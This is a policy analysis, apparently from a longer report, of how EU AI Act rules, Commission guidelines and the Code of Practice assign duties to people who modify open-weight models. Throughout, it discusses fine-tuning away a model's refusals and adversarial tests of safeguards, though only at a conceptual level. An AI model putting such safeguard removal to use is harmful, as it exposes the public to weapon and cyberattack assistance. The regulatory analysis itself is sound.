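Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and five companies then modify it in turn, each using 10% as much compute as the developer did. Together they add half of the original compute, but none comes close to the one-third threshold. The European Commission compares each modification with the original model and gives no instruction to add up earlier modifications. If each company treats the model it downloaded as the original, its share falls from 10% for the first company to about 7% for the fifth. Only the broader standard of a significant change could make one of them a provider.

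The final model in that example took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train. If the original developer had done all the training, the model would count as a systemic-risk model because it passed 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. A single modifier can also push a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP past 10^25 by adding 2 × 10^24, which is only 22% of the original compute.

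The AI Office foresaw this problem. Under its April 2025 draft, a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification brought the combined training compute above 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, how much compute the original model used. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the danger, since the original was not a systemic-risk model. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the condition because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting up the training. The Commission left it out of the final guidelines, although the AI Office's reasoning still holds. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, but it would still have to decide who the provider is, because the resulting duties fall on the provider.

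Merging models takes almost no computing, but the Commission wants estimates of a merged model's total compute to include the compute used to train all of the combined weights. If two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP are merged, the result counts as having taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for a systemic-risk model.

It is less clear whether someone who merges two models is the provider of the result. Merging alone uses almost no compute, but if the modification includes training the second model, that person has used as much as the original developer. The guidelines can support either reading, because in some cases they count only the compute that directly updates a model's weights and in others they count the cumulative total. Many people merge two fine-tuned versions of the same model. A sensible supervisor would count their shared training only once, but the Commission has not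 addressed the point.

Someone who trains a new model from scratch on another model's answers is the original developer of the new model, not a modifier of the older one. They have duties if the new model qualifies as a general-purpose model, which the Commission normally expects above 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The compute used to train the older model does not count. A new model with seven billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens of answers, takes about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and would normally fall outside the rules, however capable the older model was. Hacker and Holweg would instead presume that a distilled model inherits the older model's generality and capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. The one-third test does apply to DeepSeek's "distilled" models, because they are fine-tuned versions of other companies' models.

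**A developer that excludes the EU.** A developer outside the EU normally becomes a provider when another company builds its model into a product and sells it in the EU. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of the model on the EU market. The company that builds it into an EU product then becomes the model's provider, even if it has changed nothing. A firm with five employees could therefore have to document training it never saw, even though a firm that heavily modified another model might have no obligations. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for each model, but they may be unable to do what the law requires.

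Removing safeguards such as a model's refusals takes a negligible amount of compute. This case matters most for premise 5. Whether the modifier becomes a provider depends on whether a change far below the one-third compute threshold can still be significant.

### Whether a smaller change can count

The guidelines leave room for a modifier to become a provider without meeting the compute threshold. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the threshold only indicates when such a change is likely. Because systemic risk is a separate ground, a change could qualify by making a model more dangerous without making it more capable. The Commission also says that it will always have to assess cases individually. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge,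 2025) likewise treats the standard as a case-by-case one.

The Commission does not seem to intend that modifiers below their compute threshold can become providers. When it defines a general-purpose model, it states explicitly that a model below the threshold for models can exceptionally qualify, but it includes no such statement in the section on modifiers. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with the use of more than a third of the original compute. The AI Office's draft assumed that, as of April 2025, "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk".

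That assumption looks wrong if one compares a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon with a copy that complies. It is easier to defend if the original developer has already assessed the model on the assumption that people will remove its refusals. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the developer should do this. The Commission holds modifiers responsible for very large changes because the original developer could not have foreseen their effects, which implies that the developer should foresee cheap and common changes. Any company that publishes weights knows that somebody will soon post a version without refusals.

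On this view, the law deals with the removal of safeguards by requiring the original developer to address that risk before release. This division of work is reasonable when the original is a systemic-risk model and its developer complies with the Act. It fails when the original falls below the threshold for systemic risk, because then nobody has to assess the danger of the original or the modified version.

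A stricter reading of "significant" would also miss many of the people who cause harm. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which under the Act means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A criminal who alters a model and uses it privately has not supplied it to anyone, so is not a provider even if they use more compute than the original developer. A hobbyist who posts an altered model for free might argue that this is not a commercial activity. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, but says such examples need individual assessment.

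### The case for sparing most modifiers

The European Commission argues that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Most European businesses that use AI adapt somebody else's general-purpose model rather than train their own, and a legal duty for every adaptation would fall mainly on small firms making harmless changes.

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. In 2026, people were adding about 200 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family to Hugging Face every day. If the maker of each derived model had to send documents to the AI Office, the office would receive hundreds of files a day, many of them about compressed copies of the same model.

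A compute threshold is also easy to apply, because a small firm can work out in a few minutes whether it has any duties, without running safety tests or hiring a lawyer. The Commission allows a 30% error in estimates of compute, which hardly matters to a firm thousands of times below the threshold.

These are good reasons not to count every modifier as a provider, but weaker reasons for using compute to decide which ones count. The compute threshold exempts both a firm that tunes a model to write legal letters and a person who publishes a version that will explain how to attack a hospital's network.

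### Other tests that critics have proposed

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several possible triggers for regulating modifiers. A law could cover modifiers above a certain size, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk. It could instead set a threshold for the modification's cost or compute, but this would miss changes that increase risk while using little money or compute. Modifiers could also stay just below the threshold or redesign their training to use less compute. Another option is to base the trigger on the type of change, such as whether someone has altered a model's safety features.

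A trigger based on altered safety features is the only one of these that would directly cover the removal of refusals. Its main difficulty is that people also weaken refusals by accident, as a hospital might when it fine-tunes a model on its own records. The hospital would become a provider if the test were the result of the change, but if the test were intention, a supervisor would have to prove why somebody chose their training examples.

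Another option is to measure how the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), part of a series of studies for the Commission's research service, sets out two methods. One compares the original and modified models' abilities, or their answers to the same questions. The other uses indirect signs, such as how much compute and data the modifier used. The European Commission says the series informed its guidelines, so it had considered direct measurement before it chose compute. Direct measurement would detect missing refusals if the questions included dangerous requests. But every modifier would have to run the tests to find out whether they had any duties, and somebody would have to decide how much change makes a new model.

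As a compromise, Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, a short, structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. They take it from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how easy to notice they would be. A modifier would become a provider by crossing the compute threshold or by making a change that the review links to a major new risk.

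They reached this position after considering two simpler rules. One would treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough tests showed that the risks had not changed. They think this rule best fits the Act's purpose but would overburden small firms. The other would use only the compute threshold, which is clear but ignores evidence that even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways.

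Under the combined test, a company that fine-tunes a model on well-chosen industrial data would normally have no new duties, but one that uses data full of hate speech probably would. Connecting a model to a searchable set of documents would rarely create new duties, though it might if the documents came from a nuclear agency. Changing the weights to remove refusals typically would, however little compute it took. The heaviest duties would apply only if the risks were systemic.

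This test handles the worst cases much better than compute alone does, but it depends on modifiers reviewing their own work honestly. A careful firm might find a problem and fix it. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose already knows what the review would find and has no reason to report it. A better definition helps in that case only if a supervisor can identify the person and make them comply, or can order a website to remove the model.

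*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Hacker and Holweg's test and the compute threshold both measure how much a model has changed without first defining what the model is. For example, rewriting an instruction that a company adds before every conversation is a modification if the instruction is part of the model, but falls under different rules if it belongs to the surrounding system. The problem is smaller for open weights, because fine-tuning clearly changes the model, but it matters for filters and tools that a developer ships alongside the weights.

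A modifier below the threshold may still have to pay for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software and AI. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer, and can be liable for death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of consumers' data. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability, so a court need not use the one-third test. Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to define a substantial modification in the same way. Liability gives businesses a reason to be careful, but victims can claim only after they have been harmed, and only against someone they can find.

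### The separate route for high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished product that people use. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model with an interface and other software. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Providers of high-risk systems have duties that do not depend on training compute.

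Anyone who builds a high-risk system and places it on the market is its provider, even if they use somebody else's model unchanged. Others can become providers later if they put their own name on an existing high-risk system, change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, or substantially modify a high-risk system. In Hacker and Holweg's view, for example, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT to screen a few job applicants, even if a person checks the results.

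A "substantial modification" is a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the original provider did not plan for in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces this definition to older EU product law. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can qualify. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a credit-scoring system on biased records could become the provider of that system, even if its fine-tuning is thousands of times below the one-third threshold for the model inside it.

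These duties are not yet fully in force. The EU Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start in 2027–2028.

Even then, they will do little about the dangers that matter most for open weights. The category depends on a list of sensitive uses, and a general chatbot does not fall within it merely because it gives dangerous answers. Hacker and Holweg make the same point about a chatbot that mostly produces hate speech. A company that adapts an open-weight model to screen job applicants will have to manage its risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, while someone who publishes the same model with its refusals removed will have none of those duties.

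## What the Code of Practice asks of developers who publish weights

The EU's Code of Practice deals with open weights mainly by making the original developer consider modifiers before it releases a model. The Code is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter binds only the companies that have signed it, and only for their systemic-risk models. A modifier has duties under the chapter only if it signs and becomes the provider of such a model, normally by using more than a third of the original model's training compute. The chapter affects other modifiers only through what the original developer must foresee and do.

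Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted this chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter contains ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act, which gives companies a good reason to sign. However, the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

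### What a developer must assess before release

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and assess the model again. It must always consider loss of control, harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

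Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code lists possible sources of these risks other than the model's own abilities and tendencies. They include the developer's "release and distribution strategies", the model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. Two companies with identical models could therefore properly reach different conclusions about the risks if one plans to keep the weights on its servers and the other to publish them.

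The Code also defines "model" broadly for risk assessment, to cover every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A signatory therefore can't assess only the version that refuses dangerous requests. The definition gives "versions fine-tuned for different purposes" as an example but does not specify whether somebody else's fine-tuned version counts. This hardly matters for refusals, because a developer can easily make a version that doesn't refuse, and it will behave much like the ones modifiers post online.

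A developer must test its model with at least as much skill as the people who misuse it in the developer's risk scenarios, and fine-tuning is one of the methods listed in the Code. A simple attempt to remove refusals may be enough for a scenario involving a novice, but for a well-funded group the developer needs something closer to OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and developers must normally use outside evaluators as well.

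The developer records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, but does not need the office's approval to release the model. The report is not due until the day the model goes on the market, and the office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report justifying the release in the meantime. The delay matters little for a hosted model, which the company can still change, but if the weights are public, thousands of people may have copied them before the office receives the full test results.

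### Safeguards that must withstand fine-tuning

Measure 5.1 requires a signatory's safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the signatory plans to release the model. Because modifiers can remove trained refusals cheaply, it would be hard to call those refusals sufficiently robust for a downloadable model that could help someone build a weapon.

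Several of the safeguards that the measure gives as examples work poorly for published weights. Anyone who runs the model can switch off its input and output filters. Filtering the training data is more promising. A developer can also offer safety tools to other companies. In August 2026 Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. A business that runs Mistral's other models could use a tool like this to protect its customers, but an attacker would leave it out.

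If none of these safeguards is strong enough, Measure 4.2 allows the developer to publish a model only if its risks would be acceptable without them. The Code therefore does not ban open weights at any level of ability, but it makes publication harder to justify as models become more dangerous.

Measure 5.1 also mentions staged access, including keeping the weights private at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends a similar approach, with developers releasing a model to progressively larger groups or giving auditors full access before release. Hosting the model first lets the developer find faults while it can still fix every copy. This gives weaker evidence of what modifiers will do, because customers use the hosted model with its filters on and can't freely change its weights.

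The Code is not entirely clear on whether moving a model from a hosted service to a download requires a new assessment. A signatory must update its Model Report when the model's "affordances" change materially, and the Code discusses release strategy under that heading. But the update must come before release only when there is "a deliberate change to a model", and publishing the weights does not change them. Signatories are expected to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, so they probably have to complete the assessment before publishing the weights. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by assessing the model for downloadable release from the start.

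### Monitoring and recall after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model after it goes on the market. A publisher of weights can do much of this by searching Hugging Face for derived models, watching public forums and known malware, paying people who report flaws, and monitoring its own hosted service if it has one. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, and a public download can meet this requirement where appropriate. If the developer has a version without safeguards, evaluators should normally get access to that too, though perhaps under tighter security.

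Publishers cannot observe what someone does with a private copy of a model. The Code suggests logging a model's inputs and outputs while protecting privacy, but whoever runs the model can turn the logging off. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think this is why the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. They are right about the practical effect, though the chapter has no separate monitoring rule for open-weight models. Signatories are still discussing how to monitor models. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could help, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

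If the risks become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". A developer that has published the weights can stop hosting the model, take down the official files and ask other websites to do the same. It can also put a stricter licence on the next version, but the new licence may not affect copies people already have. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) lists Mistral weights under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that gives people irrevocable rights to use and change what they have downloaded.

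Measure 4.2 partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to act before release if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model's abilities and for people getting around its safeguards. A developer that publishes weights should need a larger margin than one that hosts its model, because it can't correct a mistake after release, but the Code doesn't set a figure for either.

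The problem is worse for older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For a model whose weights are already published, they can write the missing documents and run the missing tests, but they can't add a safeguard to copies people already hold.

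### Incident reports from modifiers

Measure 9.1 is one of the few provisions that mention modifiers directly. A signatory must tell modifiers, users and others how to report serious incidents to the company or the authorities. It must also check sources such as police reports, news stories and research papers. The measure does not require modifiers to report anything.

Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. If attackers used a signatory's open-weight model against a European bank in September, and the developer first learned of it from a public alert on 13 November, its initial report would be due by 18 November, about two months after the attack.

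The incident report should eventually explain the cause, including what the attackers typed and how they got past any safeguards. A company that hosts its model may have logs that show this. A developer that publishes weights has no logs from private copies, so it can only state what information is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that companies offering AI applications could run their own incident reporting, which would help because they can see how their customers use a model.

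If a derived model doesn't name its parent, its users may not know which developer to contact. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for model websites that records a model's ancestry, where its safety training came from and how it performed in safety tests. This would help honest modifiers send reports to the right company, but an attacker who has altered a model privately would not fill in the card.

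### When the duty to protect weights ends

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models from theft and unauthorised release. Signatories must at least plan for an attack by a hostile group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and checking the backgrounds of staff who could access the weights.

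These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Ending them on publication is sensible, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. But a developer may publish one version of a model and keep a more dangerous one, as OpenAI did with the versions of gpt-oss that it fine-tuned for biology and hacking. The Code does not state whether publishing the safer version ends the duty to protect the other. The duty should continue, because a thief could still gain from stealing the unpublished version.

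A signatory's closed model can also lose this protection when another company publishes a model's weights, because Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable weights. Under the Code's definition, the downloadable model must be a systemic-risk model, but its developer does not have to be a signatory.

Suppose a signatory releases a closed model in January and a company outside the Code publishes the weights of a stronger one in June. From June, the Code no longer requires the signatory to protect the January model's weights, without any decision by the AI Office or action by the signatory. If downloadable models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, the duty could lapse for most closed models within about half a year. The same would happen if someone stole a strong model and posted its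 weights online, because the exemption applies however the weights became available.

Signatories will probably use this rule. METR (2025) included it in a sample safety framework for them, but its version refers to open-weight models "available on the market". The Code's exemption has no such condition, so a developer could apparently rely on a model whose own developer had excluded the EU.

Amazon (2026) published test scores with its open-weight model Ergo, and these show how the comparison might work. The table gives the scores for four of the 12 tests. Higher scores are better.

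| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 9.3 | 31.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 86.5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 on all 12 tests, so OpenAI would have a fairly strong argument that GPT-5.5 is inferior, at least in these fields. Opus 4.8 is harder to classify. Kimi beats it on 11 tests but narrowly loses on FrontierSWE v2, while Ergo beats it on that test but narrowly loses on GDPval-AA. Every test therefore has a downloadable model that beats Opus 4.8, but the exemption requires a single superior model, so its classification depends on whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at everything.

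None of the 12 tests measures how much a model helps with weapons or hacking, so they can't show whether stealing either closed model would give a criminal something new.

### Two models that differ in one dangerous ability

The Code does not explain the exemption, but the likely reason is that guarding a closed model achieves little when people can already download a better one. This is persuasive unless the closed model has a dangerous ability that the downloadable one lacks.

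A closed model might score 60 on general tests and 70 on a test of dangerous biology, while a downloadable model scores 65 and 40. If "inferior" refers to general ability, the closed model is exempt, and its developer may stop protecting the best available source of help with biological weapons. If the downloadable model has to be better in every dangerous field, the developer must keep protecting the closed model.

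A careful publisher could easily create this situation by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data, as researchers recommend, and then releasing a model with excellent general abilities. On the general interpretation, the release would end the security duty for weaker closed models that still have the dangerous knowledge.

The Code's emphasis on purpose supports comparing dangerous abilities one by one. A lawyer for a signatory could reply that the drafters wrote such a test in Appendix 2, where a developer compares two models separately for each systemic risk, and might have deliberately left similar wording out of Commitment 6. Comparing abilities one by one is still the better reading, because the commitment exists to keep the risks of theft acceptable, and a general comparison would sometimes defeat that aim.

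Two other details could distort the comparison. The Code calls for comparing a single version of each model but doesn't specify which one. If a developer tested its closed model with refusals in place, the model would look less capable than it would be after a thief removed them. The comparison also ignores size. A small closed model might be weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro but more useful to someone with only one or two graphics cards, unless an equally good small model is already available.

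The exemption may do little practical harm, because companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights and often keep old and new models behind the same security systems. It also leaves the other commitments in place, so a signatory still has to prevent misuse of its hosted service.

### The safe reference model

Appendix 2 lets signatories avoid repeating work when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model with acceptable risks, called the safe reference model. The developer can then skip some of the most demanding steps: using outside evaluators, updating its Model Report every six months and publishing a summary of the report. It still has to assess the new model and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

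In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that the largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones, it can rely on the largest model's assessment for all three.

A modifier of somebody else's weights could also use this route, but only in narrow circumstances. Suppose a laboratory trains an open-weight systemic-risk model so heavily on text in local languages that the laboratory becomes a provider. It signs the Code and wants to use the original model as its safe reference model. The original must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. A newer model whose developer had not completed these steps would not qualify,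 however safe it was.

The laboratory also needs enough information about the original model. The Code presumes that a signatory has enough if it holds everything required for a full assessment, including the weights. A download provides the weights but rarely reveals the training data. The laboratory could argue that its own tests make up for the missing information, but it would have to allow a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

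It must then show that the modified model scores no higher than the original on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and that no known change to the model's safeguards makes it more dangerous. A model fine-tuned for translation might pass, but the laboratory would have to check its refusals again, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Someone who deliberately removed the refusals would fail.

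The condition for older models is lenient. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it properly, provided the signatory has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If such grounds appear later, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. If the model is downloadable, people can keep copying it during those six months.

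### Must the developer judge the worst derived model?

These provisions can support a strict reading, under which a developer may publish weights only after assessing the most dangerous derived model it can reasonably foresee. The Code counts versions without safeguards as part of the model, requires tests that match likely attackers and lists fine-tuning as a threat to safeguards. The Model Report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability. A developer that did all this honestly could not justify publication by citing the model's refusals if it knows people will remove them.

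The Code can also be read more leniently, because developers make many of the decisions. They write the scenarios, so they can choose an attacker with little money or skill. They must use "appropriate" safeguards that are "sufficiently" robust, but neither word sets a minimum. CSET points out that developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. They have to set measurable limits in advance, which prevents them from changing the limits just before a release, but they may set generous ones.

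The strict reading is much stronger for cheap and predictable changes, such as the removal of refusals, than for new abilities. An assessment that ignored such predictable changes would be hard to defend, but a developer can't be expected to foresee every training method invented in the next two years. It does have to update its Model Report when better methods make the old assessment inaccurate. With an open-weight model, the developer may be able to warn defenders through the update but can't undo the release.

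Outsiders would also find it difficult to tell whether a signatory had adopted the lenient reading. In the November 2025 version of its sample framework, METR interprets the Code as requiring each signatory to describe how it will identify, analyse and reduce systemic risks. A signatory's framework should therefore show how the company treats modifiers. But signatories have to publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET argues that this limited disclosure prevents proper public scrutiny.

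### What signatories have done

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best public evidence for the strict reading. OpenAI, which signed the Code, wrote in the model card that a rigorous assessment of open weights should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". It ran such tests before publishing gpt-oss by trying to make the model dangerous.

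OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do with open-weight models in biology. It found that on most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues report that the comparisons with closed and open models both contributed to the decision to publish. The comparison with open models is a marginal-risk argument, and its weakness is that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

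This shows that a developer can follow the strict reading, but not that the Code made OpenAI do so. OpenAI tested the model under its Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates the version then in force to April 2025, three months before the Code came out.

Mistral, another signatory, offers some evidence for the lenient reading. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* records Mistral's statement that those who deploy the open-weight model "bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". This may be an ordinary division of work, because a hospital, for example, knows better than Mistral what its patients need. But it would be a poor safeguard against someone who removes the model's refusals, since that person does not intend to add other controls.

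Mistral's earlier disclosures were thin. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that it had published only a framework for moderating inputs, and no further tests of dangerous abilities. In December the European Open Source AI Index found no proper model card for one of Mistral's open-weight models, only a page pointing to a company blog post. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing how it obtains training data. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether Mistral filters dangerous knowledge out of that data, the safeguard most likely to survive modification.

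None of this proves that Mistral has broken the Code. It may have given the AI Office a much more detailed confidential report, and the chapter would not apply to Medium 3.5 if that model is not a systemic-risk model. The AI Office can now demand the information it needs to find out. If it wants the strict reading to prevail, it could ask every signatory that publishes weights, before each release, for the results of its tests on a version of the model with the refusals removed.

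## Whom supervisors in the EU and the United States can reach

Premise 5 of the argument is that downstream modifiers either have no legal duties or are beyond a supervisor's practical reach, meaning that it cannot identify them or cannot make them comply. These are separate problems. Most commercial modifiers are easy to reach but have no duties. The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models have duties in the EU, but the EU may struggle to enforce them. Someone who alters a model anonymously usually has no duties and cannot be reached.

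### Who signed the EU's Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first list, in August 2025, had 26 names.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Maynard, who compares companies' training-data summaries, notes that xAI says in its summary for Grok 4.5 that it has not signed the Code. xAI may mean only the chapters it declined.

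Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either. Of the six companies that publish the leading open-weight models, only Amazon and Mistral have signed. Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August 2026, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

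### What binds a company that did not sign

The AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it has signed the Code. Meta, for example, has not signed any part of the Code but has published a summary of the training data for one of its Muse models, as the Act requires.

Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will enjoy more trust, while providers that refuse to sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

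Signing the Code matters particularly for open-weight models, because the Code requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The Act itself sets only general duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The AI Office could argue that a provider breaches these duties if anyone can remove a downloadable model's refusals in a few minutes, but it would have to win that argument against a company that never accepted the Code's more specific rule.

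These general duties apply only if the model counts as a systemic-risk model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's simple formula then gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but newer models are often larger. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and Alibaba was already training on up to 18 trillion in 2024. The leading Chinese models of 2026 may therefore count as systemic-risk models. A provider is supposed to notify the Commission when its model crosses the threshold. If it does not, the AI Office has to estimate the compute or ask the Commission to designate the model.

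EU supervisors generally cannot reach models released before August 2025 until August 2027, the deadline for those models to comply. These models include DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, all of which people can still download.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had three main powers over providers of general-purpose models. Christoph describes them as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the second and third steps, it can hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider then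 makes promises about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million or less. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

Open weights make the AI Office's power to test models easier to use. The Office needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model properly, but it can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. It can also fine-tune the model to see what a modifier could do. It would still need the developer's help to learn what was in the training data or to examine an unpublished version. If a foreign publisher ignores its letters, the AI Office can therefore still learn a good deal about how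 dangerous the model is, but it may be unable to make the company reduce the danger.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not sufficient. This approach works best with companies that already talk to the AI Office, most of which have signed the Code.

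The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Forkast reports that the whole office is recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring it to about 165 people, who also do many other jobs. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph.

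Money is only part of the EU AI Office's difficulty in hiring. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer for *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that very few AI experts have European nationality, and that many of those who do move to the United States for higher pay or prefer other European cities to Brussels. The office can also draw on its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

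One of the main arguments for supervising only a few firms is that a small staff can oversee a dozen large developers. The same staff could not examine every derived model, even if the law covered them all. The AI Office's new reporting tools reflect this focus on large developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a general-purpose model can report that model's provider. Providers have no equivalent channel for reporting someone who has dangerously altered their model.

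### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in dealings with EU authorities.

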